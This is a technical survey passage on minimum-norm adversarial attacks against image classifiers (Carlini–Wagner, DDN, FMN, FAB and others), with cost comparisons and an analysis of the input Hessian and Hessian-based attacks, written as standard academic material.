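Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, who had replaced the requirement that the network be wrong with a penalty for being right. When any wrong class will do, the ℓ2 attack minimises

‖r‖₂² + c · max( zₜ(x + r) − highest other logit, −κ )

Here c sets the weight of the penalty. With the usual κ = 0, the penalty equals the logit margin while the network classifies the image correctly and is zero once it doesn't. After the perturbed image crosses the boundary, only the size term remains, and it pulls the image back towards the original. A larger κ makes the attack look for a more confident mistake. Carlini and Wagner mostly ran a version that aims at a chosen wrong class.

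Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties for failing to change the classification and found that the choice could change the size of the perturbation by a factor of three. Penalties based on logits work well because logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, which keeps the balance between the penalty and the perturbation size fairly steady. Probabilities follow an S-shaped curve instead. For one penalty based on probabilities, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and ½ at the closest adversarial example, so a penalty weight large enough to start the search was far too large by the end.

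The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping the values after each step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, including Adam, the one that Carlini and Wagner used. They instead wrote the perturbed image in terms of a new variable u:

x + r = ½ (tanh(u) + 1)

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so every value of u gives a valid pixel and the optimiser can change u freely. For example, u = 0 gives 0.5 and u = 2 gives 0.98.

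The remaining problem is choosing the weight c. In the circle example, the attack minimises ‖r‖₂² + c · max(F(x + r), 0). If c = 0.3, the minimum is only 0.21 from the input, where the network is still right. For any c of at least 0.5, the minimum is the nearest boundary point. In general, if the true minimum of the sum makes the network wrong, it is the shortest adversarial perturbation, because the penalty is zero for all such perturbations and a shorter one would give a smaller sum.

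Gradient descent doesn't always find that minimum. When c is large, the first steps reduce the penalty without regard to the size of the perturbation, so the search can end at a more distant boundary point. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works for each image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best values of c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵.

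Each optimisation step needs one gradient of the penalty, but the search over c repeats the whole optimisation for each value it tries. When Carlini and Wagner compared penalties, they used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each. Later comparisons used nine values, which still took tens of thousands of gradients per image.

This search broke defensive distillation, which had reportedly reduced attack success from 95% to 0.5%. The defence trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, while dividing the logits by a constant such as 100. At test time it removes the division, so the logits become about 100 times larger. The softmax then saturates, and the gradients that earlier attacks rely on round to zero, as in the rescaling example in the previous section. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits directly and succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 perturbation for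 the easiest wrong class was 1.7, compared with 1.36 on the undefended network.

### Adjusting direction and size separately

Rony and colleagues removed the penalty weight altogether. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image and changes the sphere's radius as it goes. Each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point and rescale it to a fixed length.
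2. Add this step to the perturbation, which may change its direction.
3. Reduce the radius by 5% if the current point fools the network, or increase it by 5% if it doesn't.
4. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius and clip the pixels to the valid range.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it finds. Normalising the gradient prevents the steps from becoming tiny when the network is confident, unless the gradient has rounded to exactly zero. Each iteration requires one gradient computation, and a typical run has 100 to 1,000 iterations.

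In the circle example, the radius starts at 1 and first rises to 1.05, because the original input doesn't fool the classifier. After 15 reductions it is 0.49, just inside the boundary. It then alternates between values on either side of 0.5. Each increase and decrease together multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the alternating values drift down slowly and the search becomes finer than its 5% steps.

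*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Its attack, fast minimum-norm (FMN), uses the gradient of the logit margin instead of the cross-entropy. FMN also allows the perturbation to be shorter than the current limit, whereas DDN always stretches it to the full radius, which hinders the search in norms that favour changing only a few pixels.

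FMN sets the limit with DeepFool's distance estimate until it finds its first adversarial example, so the first limit on the circle is 0.75. From then on, it lowers the limit after each success and raises it after each failure, by amounts that shrink over the run. Each iteration again needs one gradient and a projection, and the projection takes little compute in all four norms. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), adds an automatic search over the attack's settings.

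### Moving along the boundary

DDN and FMN normally start at the original image. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class, such as an ordinary image of something else. The attack searches between this image and the original to find a point on the decision boundary, then moves along the boundary towards the original.

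At each step, the gradient of the logit gap gives the local orientation of the boundary. The attack treats the boundary as flat nearby and looks for the point on it closest to the original image, subject to a limited step length and valid pixel values. This requires computing one gradient and solving a small optimisation problem, which Pintor and colleagues describe as relatively demanding computationally.

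Brendel and colleagues report that the attack is more reliable than other gradient attacks under gradient masking and needs almost no tuning. The starting point may help because the two leading classes have almost equal logits near the boundary, so the softmax is less likely to be saturated there than at a confidently classified image. The attack still needs useful gradients near the boundary.

FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, also uses local linear approximations to stay near the boundary, but it doesn't need an adversarial starting image. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), FAB resists gradient masking because it has no step size and isn't affected by rescaling the logits. However, it failed completely against the discontinuous defence in the previous section.

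### Perturbation sizes and costs

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran seven attacks on the same networks. Each cell in the table below gives the median ℓ2 perturbation, followed by the number of gradient computations per image. ALMA is a penalty method that adjusts the penalty weight during a single run.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary Wide ResNet | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
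|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 / 14 | 0.31 / 23 | 1.36 / 34 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 / 90,000 | 0.21 / 82,667 | 1.17 / 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.13 / 100 | 0.17 / 1,000 | 1.10 / 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.11 / 100 | 0.10 / 1,000 | 0.82 / 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11 / 100 | 0.10 / 900 | 0.81 / 900 |
| ALMA | 0.10 / 100 | 0.10 / 100 | 0.85 / 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 / 25 | 0.09 / 37 | 0.80 / 49 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack used about 900 times as many gradients as FMN on CIFAR-10 and found a slightly longer perturbation. DeepFool needed the least computation but overestimated the distance to the boundary by a factor of at least 1.7 on all three networks. SuperDeepFool had the smallest median perturbation in every column, but only by about 0.01.

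On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, ALMA found smaller perturbations than SuperDeepFool, with a median of 1.26 against 1.37, but it used 1,000 gradients against SuperDeepFool's 52. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on under 5% of images there. SuperDeepFool's developers ran these tests themselves, and their figures for DeepFool aren't fully consistent. Their table gives 0.26 for the Wide ResNet, while their line-search experiment gives 0.19 for what appears to be the same network.

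Rony and colleagues found a smaller gap between the older methods. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation was 0.150 for DeepFool with 25 gradients, 0.133 for DDN with 100, and 0.145 for Carlini–Wagner with about 36,000. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took DDN under ten minutes and Carlini–Wagner more than 35 hours. DeepFool had the lowest median on ImageNet, 0.27 to DDN's 0.32, but failed on 1.5% of the images.

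The implementation can matter as much as the algorithm. Carlini and Wagner reported average CIFAR-10 perturbations of 0.85 for their own version of DeepFool and 0.17 for their attack. Rony and colleagues used the same architecture and training settings, but took DeepFool from a public software library. They obtained 0.18 for DeepFool and 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, so most of the original fivefold gap probably came from the DeepFool implementation.

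DeepFool overestimates the distance to the decision boundary by more on networks that resist attack. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, its median perturbation was 5.29, compared with 2.11 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.90 for DDN. At an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, the network's robust accuracy is 93.1% when measured with DeepFool alone, but 67.3% when measured with the smallest perturbation from all three attacks.

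Neither comparison includes the Brendel and Bethge attack. Pintor and colleagues included it in theirs, tuned the settings of every attack and allowed each at least 1,000 forward passes. FMN performed about as well as the best ℓ2 attacks, and it was faster and generally found smaller perturbations in the other norms.

### Which attacks remain in use

Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 mostly use the newer methods. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a benchmark of 102 attacks in which DDN was among the four most consistently strong. Scionis and colleagues (2026) include DDN, FMN and ALMA in their attack pool, but not DeepFool, SuperDeepFool, Carlini–Wagner or the Brendel and Bethge attack. Their evaluation therefore can't confirm SuperDeepFool's lead.

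From this pool, Scionis and colleagues selected combinations of attacks that work well together. They kept ALMA for ℓ2 and FMN for the other three norms, but did not keep DDN. The combinations for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ also include a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, which estimates its first radius from the local gradient. Like FMN, it then shrinks the radius after each success and expands it after each failure.

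FAB is still used as part of AutoAttack. The Carlini–Wagner attack is now mainly a reference point, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as a stronger test of defences than the fast gradient sign method. FMN also minimises the Carlini–Wagner logit margin as its loss.

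## The Hessian with respect to the input, and why it matters for the search

PGD, DDN and FMN recompute the gradient after every step because it changes as the image changes. After a small step r from the image x, the gradient is about g + Hr, where g is the gradient at x and H is the Hessian with respect to the input. The Hessian can therefore help find perturbations that a single gradient misses, but its usefulness depends on where the curvature comes from.

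### Curvature from the softmax and from the logits

The cross-entropy loss is L = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) − zₜ. Let y be the label vector, with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of L with respect to the logit zₖ is pₖ − yₖ, and differentiating once more gives the n × n matrix

P = diag(p) − ppᵀ

This matrix has pₖ(1 − pₖ) on its diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the n × D matrix whose k-th row is the gradient of zₖ with respect to the image. The chain rule then gives

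g = Jᵀ(p − y)

H = JᵀPJ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ

The first term of H is the curvature that the softmax and the logarithm add, even when the logits are linear. The second is the curvature of the logits. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) splits the Hessian of a squared loss the same way and calls the first part by its standard name, the Gauss–Newton term.

For a direction v, the entries of Jv are the slopes s₁, …, sₙ of the logits along v. The curvature from the first term is

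vᵀJᵀPJv = Σₖ pₖsₖ² − (Σₖ pₖsₖ)²

which is the variance of the slopes when each class has weight pₖ. A variance is never negative, so this term never bends the loss downward. It is zero if all the logits rise at the same rate, because the probabilities then stay the same.

In a ReLU network, the logits are linear functions of the image until some unit switches on or off, so their second derivatives are zero at almost every image, which leaves H = JᵀPJ. Yao and colleagues used this in 2018 to prove that H has no negative eigenvalues and that its rank is at most the number of classes. The rank is in fact at most one less than the number of classes, because P maps the all-ones vector to zero. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, at most nine of the Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero.

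JᵀPJ also doesn't depend on the label y. The label affects the gradient of the loss but not this part of the curvature, so on a ReLU network H is the same whether the attack targets a chosen wrong class or any wrong class.

The second term reappears with smooth activations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) points out that many vision transformers use one such activation, GELU. In networks with smooth activations, H depends on the label and can have negative eigenvalues and full rank. The second term's weights, pₖ − yₖ, shrink towards zero as the network becomes confident in the right answer.

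### When the curvature follows the gradient

With two classes, let p be the probability of the true class and w the gradient of the logit gap. A ReLU network then has g = −(1 − p)w and

H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ = p/(1 − p) · ggᵀ

The loss curves only along the gradient, so the Hessian changes the estimate of how far an attack has to go, but the best direction is still the gradient.

With more classes, the loss can also curve in other directions. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0, as in the first section, and their gradients are perpendicular and have length 1, the non-zero eigenvalues of H are 0.37 and 0.12. The cosine between the top eigenvector and the gradient of the loss is 0.99. If the three logits are equal instead, the two eigenvalues are also equal, so no single direction has the most curvature.

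Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, proved a general version for a network that assigns almost all the probability to one class and divides the rest equally among many others. H then has approximately rank one, in the sense that the square of its largest eigenvalue far exceeds the sum of the squares of the others. Its top eigenvector is almost parallel to the gradient.

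They studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction, but computed them by maximising the same Taylor expansion that an attack uses. On 1,000 ImageNet images, adding H changed the solution considerably when the network wasn't confident, but hardly at all when it was. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, H therefore adds most to the gradient when at least three classes compete.

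### A flat boundary with a curved loss

A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, but its loss still has a non-zero Hessian. Suppose that a two-class linear classifier has a weight vector w of length 1 and that an input has a logit gap of 2, so the boundary is exactly 2 away. The only non-zero eigenvalue of H is p(1 − p), or 0.105. Multiplying both logits by a constant k leaves every prediction and the boundary unchanged, but it changes this eigenvalue to k²p(1 − p), with p recomputed from the new logits:

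| Logits multiplied by | Top eigenvalue at the input | Top eigenvalue on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 25 |

On the boundary the eigenvalue grows with the square of k. At the input it eventually falls almost to zero, because the softmax saturates.

The curvature in this example only corrects for the shape of the softmax. The loss is 0.127 at the input and has to rise by 0.566 to reach log 2 ≈ 0.693. Dividing this rise by the gradient's length of 0.119 gives an estimated distance of 4.75. Including H reduces the estimate to 2.34. The formula from the previous section, which divides the logit gap by its slope, gives the exact distance of 2 without second derivatives.

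In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues object to the plain Hessian for a related reason. Multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its Hessian by the same constant, but doesn't make the function any less linear. They therefore divide the largest absolute eigenvalue of H by the length of the gradient, and call the result normalised curvature. This removes the effect of rescaling the loss, but not of rescaling the logits inside the softmax. For the linear classifier above, normalised curvature equals kp, which is 0.88 for the original logits and about 10 when they are ten times larger.

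*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents an attack that uses only predicted labels. To study the attack's path, the paper uses the top eigenvalue of the loss Hessian to estimate how sharply the decision boundary bends. At a boundary between two classes of a ReLU network, however, this eigenvalue is a quarter of the squared slope of the logit gap, whatever the boundary's shape. Measuring how the boundary itself bends requires a different formula, given in a later section.

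A small H doesn't guarantee robustness either. Yao and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with different batch sizes, the number of images that training processes at once. On test images, the network trained with batches of 512 had a lower average top eigenvalue than the one trained with batches of 32 (100 against 235) and a smaller average gradient (10.4 against 23.6). Yet a sign step of 0.02 reduced its accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 31.2% for the other network. They suggest that large batches produce less stable boundaries. Larger logits could have the same effect, as in the linear example, but they didn't test this.

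### Small kinks that add up to a curve

In a ReLU network, H can also be zero where the function clearly bends. Consider a sum of small ReLU units:

f(x) = 0.1 · [max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.1) + max(0, x − 0.2) + …]

Each unit adds 0.1 to the slope once x passes its kink. Between kinks the slope is constant, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Yet at every kink f(x) equals x²/2 + 0.05x, which is 0.55 at x = 1 and 2.1 at x = 2. At scales much larger than 0.1, f is close to a parabola with second derivative 1.

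A finite difference can detect this bend. It divides the change in slope between x and x + h by the step h:

| x | h | Slope at x | Slope at x + h | Estimated second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.595 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1 |

A step of 0.01 crosses a kink from only one starting point in ten, but the estimate there is 10, so the average over starting points is still 1. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) states the general rule. If the input to a ReLU varies across examples, the second derivative of its average output equals the density of examples at the kink, even though the second derivative is zero for almost every individual example.

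Whether a measurement of curvature should include ReLU kinks depends on its purpose. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) studies how to recover a network's weights from its smooth curvature, so it treats a response from a ReLU kink as a separate effect. But an adversarial perturbation has a finite length, and every kink it crosses changes the loss it reaches. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures the input Hessian with a finite step size h, arguing that the limit h → 0 can capture very local variations that are irrelevant to an attack.

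The results about sign and rank no longer hold for a finite h. For example, −max(0, x) has no negative second derivative anywhere, but a finite difference across its kink is negative. Yao and colleagues similarly note that the absence of negative eigenvalues in their theorem doesn't make the loss convex. So a finite-difference estimate can have negative eigenvalues and more than n − 1 non-zero ones, and two estimates are comparable only if they use similar values of h.

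Researchers can also smooth the network before differentiating it. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) keeps the trained weights but replaces each ReLU with the softplus function, log(1 + exp(βa))/β, which spreads the kink over a width of roughly 1/β. This can shift the predictions slightly. *SmoothHess* (2023) averages the network over Gaussian noise around the image and estimates the Hessian of that average from gradients alone. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a second derivative within 2% of 1, except near x = 0. With both methods, researchers must choose how much to smooth, by setting β or the width of the noise.

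### Computing with H without storing it

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values, so its Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries. Most calculations don't need the whole matrix, only its product with a few vectors. The simplest way to compute such a product is the finite difference

Hv ≈ (∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)) / h

which takes one extra gradient once g is known. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, explains the problem with a very small h: the subtraction involves two nearly identical vectors, so most of the significant digits cancel. He derived an exact method by differentiating the steps of backpropagation themselves. An equivalent form of it computes the single number gᵀv and then backpropagates through that calculation:

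Hv = ∇(gᵀv), with v held fixed

Pearlmutter derived his formulas for weights, but they also apply to pixels. In theory, an exact Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts timed both with respect to the weights of three large networks. A product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX software library, and four to five times as long in PyTorch for two of the networks.

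On a ReLU network, the exact and finite-difference Hessian-vector products can differ greatly. The exact method returns JᵀPJv, with no contribution from the kinks, while a finite difference includes every kink between x and x + hv. Two correct programs can therefore find different top eigenvalues for the same network and image.

Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue from these products. *PyHessian* (2019), a software library for Hessians with respect to the weights, uses a version that carries over directly to the input:

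1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Hv.
3. Replace v with Hv / ‖Hv‖₂.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimated eigenvalue vᵀHv settles.

Each Hessian-vector product multiplies the component of v along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value comes to dominate. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 1, a vector that starts at 45° to the top eigenvector is 5.7° away after one product and 0.6° away after two. If they are 10 and 9, it takes 22 products to shrink the second component tenfold relative to the first. The method can return a negative eigenvalue, as *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) warns. This can happen with finite differences or smooth activations, but not with exact products on a ReLU network.

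The Lanczos algorithm improves on power iteration by using all the vectors generated so far, instead of only the latest. After m − 1 products, power iteration has generated v, Hv, H²v and so on up to Hᵐ⁻¹v. Lanczos builds perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, then solves a small m × m problem to find the best approximate eigenvectors within it. Each step still needs one product, but Lanczos usually needs far fewer steps and finds several eigenvalues at once. If H has only two distinct eigenvalues, even ones as close as 10 and 9, Lanczos is exact after two products. *Cockpit* (2021), a debugging tool for training, cites tests in which power iteration needed more than 100 times as many arithmetic operations as a method closely related to Lanczos. The tool still uses power iteration because the better solver available to its developers didn't run on graphics processors.

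Granziol applied the Lanczos algorithm to the input Hessian of 110-layer CIFAR networks. The training data had been poisoned by adding a small pattern and a false label to some of the images. When the share of poisoned images was large enough, the pattern was visible in the top eigenvector displayed as an image. The attack became effective at a lower share, before the pattern was visible.

For a ReLU network with few classes, the non-zero eigenvalues of JᵀPJ can be found quickly by computing J with one backward pass per logit and then solving an n × n eigenvalue problem. For CIFAR-10 this takes ten backward passes, the same number as a short PGD run. A similar decomposition took Singla and colleagues about 4.2 seconds per image for an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti. *TASTE* (2026) uses the same structure to compute second derivatives of class probabilities from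 the logits' first derivatives alone.

### The smallest perturbation under a quadratic model

Let c be the rise in loss that causes a mistake. With two classes, this is log 2 − L(x). With more classes no single loss value marks the boundary, so c is an approximation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues look for the shortest r that satisfies

gᵀr + ½rᵀHr ≥ c

The solution follows from the growing sphere in the first section. The sphere first touches the surface where the modelled loss has risen by c, and at that point r is parallel to the modelled gradient, g + Hr. For some positive number μ, therefore, r = μ(g + Hr), which rearranges to

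r = μ(I − μH)⁻¹g

Let γᵢ be the component of g along the eigenvector vᵢ. The matching component of r is

rᵢ = μγᵢ / (1 − μλᵢ)

μ is the value between 0 and 1/λ at which the modelled rise equals c, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. When c is small, μ is close to 0 and r is almost parallel to the gradient. As c grows, μ approaches 1/λ, the denominator for the top eigenvector approaches zero, and r turns towards that eigenvector. Curvature therefore matters more for images further from the boundary.

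If the gradient has no component along the top eigenvector, μ can reach 1/λ, and the formula no longer determines that component of r. This happens in the two-pixel example from the earlier sections, where the slopes are 1 and 0 and the curvatures are 0 and 20, so μ = 1/20 and r₁ = 0.05. The rest of the allowed length goes to the second pixel, which gives (0.05, 0.19), the best perturbation found earlier.

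The formula differs from Newton's method, whose direction H⁻¹g divides each γᵢ by λᵢ and so favours the directions with the least curvature. Newton's method solves for a point where the gradient is zero, but an attacker needs a point where the loss is high. The next section describes attacks that use H⁻¹g anyway.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues bound the length of the best r without solving for it. Let ν be the top eigenvalue of H, assumed positive here, and u its unit eigenvector. Then

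‖g‖/ν · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ |gᵀu|/ν · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

For the lower bound, suppose r has length a. The slope term contributes at most ‖g‖a, and the curvature term at most ½νa². A perturbation that reaches c must therefore satisfy ‖g‖a + ½νa² ≥ c, and solving for a gives the left-hand side. The upper bound comes from moving along the eigenvector u, with its sign chosen so that the loss rises. Moving a distance a in that direction raises the loss by |gᵀu|a + ½νa². Setting this equal to c and solving for a gives the right-hand side, which is an upper bound because the smallest perturbation that reaches c can't be longer than this one.

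Both bounds shrink as ν grows, so for a given slope, more upward curvature means a nearer boundary. The bounds are equal if the gradient is parallel to u. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with ordinary training, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43, compared with roughly 0.02 for random directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the bounds as approximately tight, but this overstates their tightness for ordinary networks, since at a cosine of 0.43 the upper bound can be up to 2.3 times the lower one.

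### A worked example

Let g = (1, 0.2), H = diag(1, 10) and c = 1. The slope is five times steeper along the first pixel, but the curvature is ten times greater along the second. Ignoring H, the estimated distance is c/‖g‖₂ = 0.981. With H included, the distance to the boundary depends on the direction:

| Direction | Angle from the first axis | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| H⁻¹g | 1° | 0.730 |
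| Gradient | 11° | 0.678 |
| Top eigenvector | 90° | 0.428 |
| Best direction | 75° | 0.416 |

For the gradient row, the slope along the gradient is 1.020 and the curvature is 1.346, so the distance a solves 1.020a + 0.673a² = 1. The best perturbation is about (0.105, 0.402), with μ ≈ 0.0953, just below its limit of 0.1.

The gradient direction needs a perturbation 63% longer than necessary, and the Newton direction needs an even longer one. A perturbation along the top eigenvector is only 3% longer than necessary, although the slope in that direction is small. The lower bound is 0.357, and the upper bound, which is by construction the distance along the top eigenvector, is 0.428. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give simpler lower and upper bounds, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³ and c/|gᵀu|, but here they equal −17.9 and 5, which is far too loose to be useful.

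### Repeated gradient steps use curvature too

An attack can find nearly the same perturbation without computing H. Suppose that it starts at x, computes the gradient, scales it to length 0.416 and uses the result as its perturbation. It then computes the gradient at the perturbed point, rescales that to the same length, and continues in this way:

| Gradients used | Perturbation | Angle | Rise in loss |
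|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.408, 0.082) | 11° | 0.541 |
| 2 | (0.337, 0.243) | 36° | 0.739 |
| 3 | (0.188, 0.371) | 63° | 0.968 |
| 4 | (0.121, 0.398) | 73° | 1.000 |
| 5 | (0.108, 0.402) | 75° | 1.001 |

After five gradients, the perturbation is almost exactly the best one. The gradient at x + r is g + Hr, so each new gradient contains a Hessian-vector product. r stops changing when it is parallel to g + Hr, the condition that defines the best perturbation. If H has no negative eigenvalues, the modelled loss is convex and no step can lower it, because the new r maximizes the linear approximation at the old r, and a convex function never falls below its linear approximation.

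This procedure is ℓ2 PGD with a very large step size, because the projection then discards almost everything except the direction of the latest gradient. It is also power iteration with g added at every step. Virtual adversarial training trains a network to predict similar probabilities for x and x + r, and measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero at r = 0 and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero and the procedure matches power iteration exactly. The Hessian of the divergence at r = 0 is JᵀPJ, the part of H that doesn't depend on the label, so the method also works on unlabelled images.

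*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) therefore computes each step of power iteration as one normalised gradient at a slightly perturbed image. According to *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a single step was enough for good results on several benchmarks. The quadratic approximation of this divergence is the same for the top eigenvector u and for −u, so *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) evaluates the divergence in both directions and keeps the direction where it is larger. For the ordinary loss with gradient g, the quadratic model gives a larger loss for the sign of u that makes gᵀu positive.

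*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves a related equivalence for attacks that maximise the distance between clean and perturbed logits. If the perturbation stays within one linear piece of the network, projected gradient ascent with an infinitely large step size is a power method on J. A single-step attack is one iteration of that method and usually approximates the most sensitive direction poorly. The paper gives this as a reason that training on single-step attacks doesn't protect a network from iterative ones.

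With small steps and no rescaling, the path bends more gradually. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, derive the perturbation after m gradient steps of size α under the quadratic model. Its component along vᵢ is

((1 + αλᵢ)ᵐ − 1) / λᵢ · γᵢ

The factor (1 + αλᵢ)ᵐ grows fastest for the largest eigenvalue. In the worked example with α = 0.05, the perturbation after one step is (0.05, 0.01), parallel to the gradient. After seven steps it is (0.407, 0.322), and the loss has risen by more than 1 for the first time. Its length is then 0.52, shorter than a perturbation along the gradient would have to be, but longer than the best perturbation because the path followed the gradient at first.

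Cheng and colleagues assume that the perturbation switches few ReLU units on or off, and report that the formula fitted real perturbations well on sixteen ReLU networks. The exponential growth must eventually stop, because p − y is bounded, which also bounds the gradient Jᵀ(p − y) within one linear piece.

Gradient steps don't rely on that assumption, because the attack computes each gradient at the point it has reached. If the path crosses many ReLU kinks, the next gradient includes their combined effect, which an exact Hessian at x leaves out. Each Hessian-vector product takes as much compute as two or more gradients, which PGD could use for further steps. A Hessian-based attack therefore has to gain more from each product than PGD would gain from those steps.

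## Attacks that use the Hessian

The first attack on deep networks avoided the cost of Hessian-vector products by estimating curvature from gradients that it needed anyway.

### Curvature from successive gradients

That attack, by Szegedy and colleagues, used a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

When L-BFGS takes a step s and the gradient changes by q, Hs ≈ q, so the pair (s, q) gives the curvature along s without an extra gradient evaluation. If H = diag(1, 10), as in the previous section's worked example, a step of (0.1, 0.1) changes the gradient by (0.1, 1), and the curvature along the step is sᵀq / sᵀs = 5.5, halfway between the two eigenvalues. L-BFGS combines the last few pairs into an estimate of H⁻¹ times the gradient. On CIFAR-10, ten pairs give the curvature along at most ten independent directions in a 3,072-dimensional input space. Because the steps have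 a finite length, q also includes the effect of any ReLU kinks the step crosses.

Dividing by the curvature suits an attack like this one, which lowers the loss of a chosen wrong class. Let g′ be the gradient of that loss. On a ReLU network its Hessian is the same H as for the true class. If the attack adds a penalty of c‖r‖² for the size of the perturbation, the quadratic model of the sum has its minimum at

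r = −(2cI + H)⁻¹g′

The component of g′ along each eigenvector vᵢ is divided by 2c + λᵢ. Strongly curved directions get less of the perturbation because the loss stops falling sooner there.

An attack that raises the true class's loss needs the opposite correction. It minimises c‖r‖² − L(x + r), and the quadratic model gives

r = (2cI − H)⁻¹g

The divisor is now 2c − λᵢ, so the perturbation is larger along strongly curved directions. This is the previous section's formula for the smallest perturbation, with μ = 1/(2c). In the worked example, c = 5.25 gives the best perturbation, (0.105, 0.402), in a single Newton step. The formula works only if 2c is larger than the largest eigenvalue. Otherwise the loss grows faster than the penalty in some direction, and the quadratic model has no minimum.

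### Dividing the gradient by the Hessian

Yao and colleagues tested two attacks that raise the true class's loss but divide by H itself:

r = ε · sign(H⁻¹g)

r = ε · H⁻¹g / ‖H⁻¹g‖₂

They solved Hv = g for v = H⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, which needs one Hessian-vector product per step. The method requires that H have no negative eigenvalues, which their theorem about ReLU networks guarantees. The table gives the accuracy after each attack. The ℓ∞ limits were 0.1 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10, and the ℓ2 limits were 2.8 and 1.2, respectively.

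| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.32% | 79.46% |
| Gradient sign, one step | ℓ∞ | 60.37% | 15.25% |
| Gradient sign, ten steps | ℓ∞ | 77.27% | 4.46% |
| Sign of H⁻¹g | ℓ∞ | 82.04% | 29.64% |
| Gradient, one step | ℓ2 | 14.32% | 12.37% |
| H⁻¹g | ℓ2 | 33.21% | 22.93% |

Both Hessian attacks were weaker than the matching one-step gradient attack on both datasets. The paper's discussion describes them as doing well on MNIST, but its results contradict this. Ten sign steps also did less damage than one on MNIST, so the iterative attack probably had poor settings there.

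Examples from the Hessian attacks were also less useful for training. Yao and colleagues trained more CIFAR-10 networks on each kind of example, then tested these networks on examples made for the original network. Average accuracy over the five attacks was 62.5% after training on one-step sign examples, but 49.7% and 52.2% after training on the two Hessian versions.

Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weakness. The first is that the CIFAR-10 Hessian has about 3,000 rows but a rank of at most ten, which makes Hv = g hard to solve accurately. The second is that the input Hessian doesn't track robustness directly, and the most effective attack would push the image towards the decision boundary instead of only maximising the loss.

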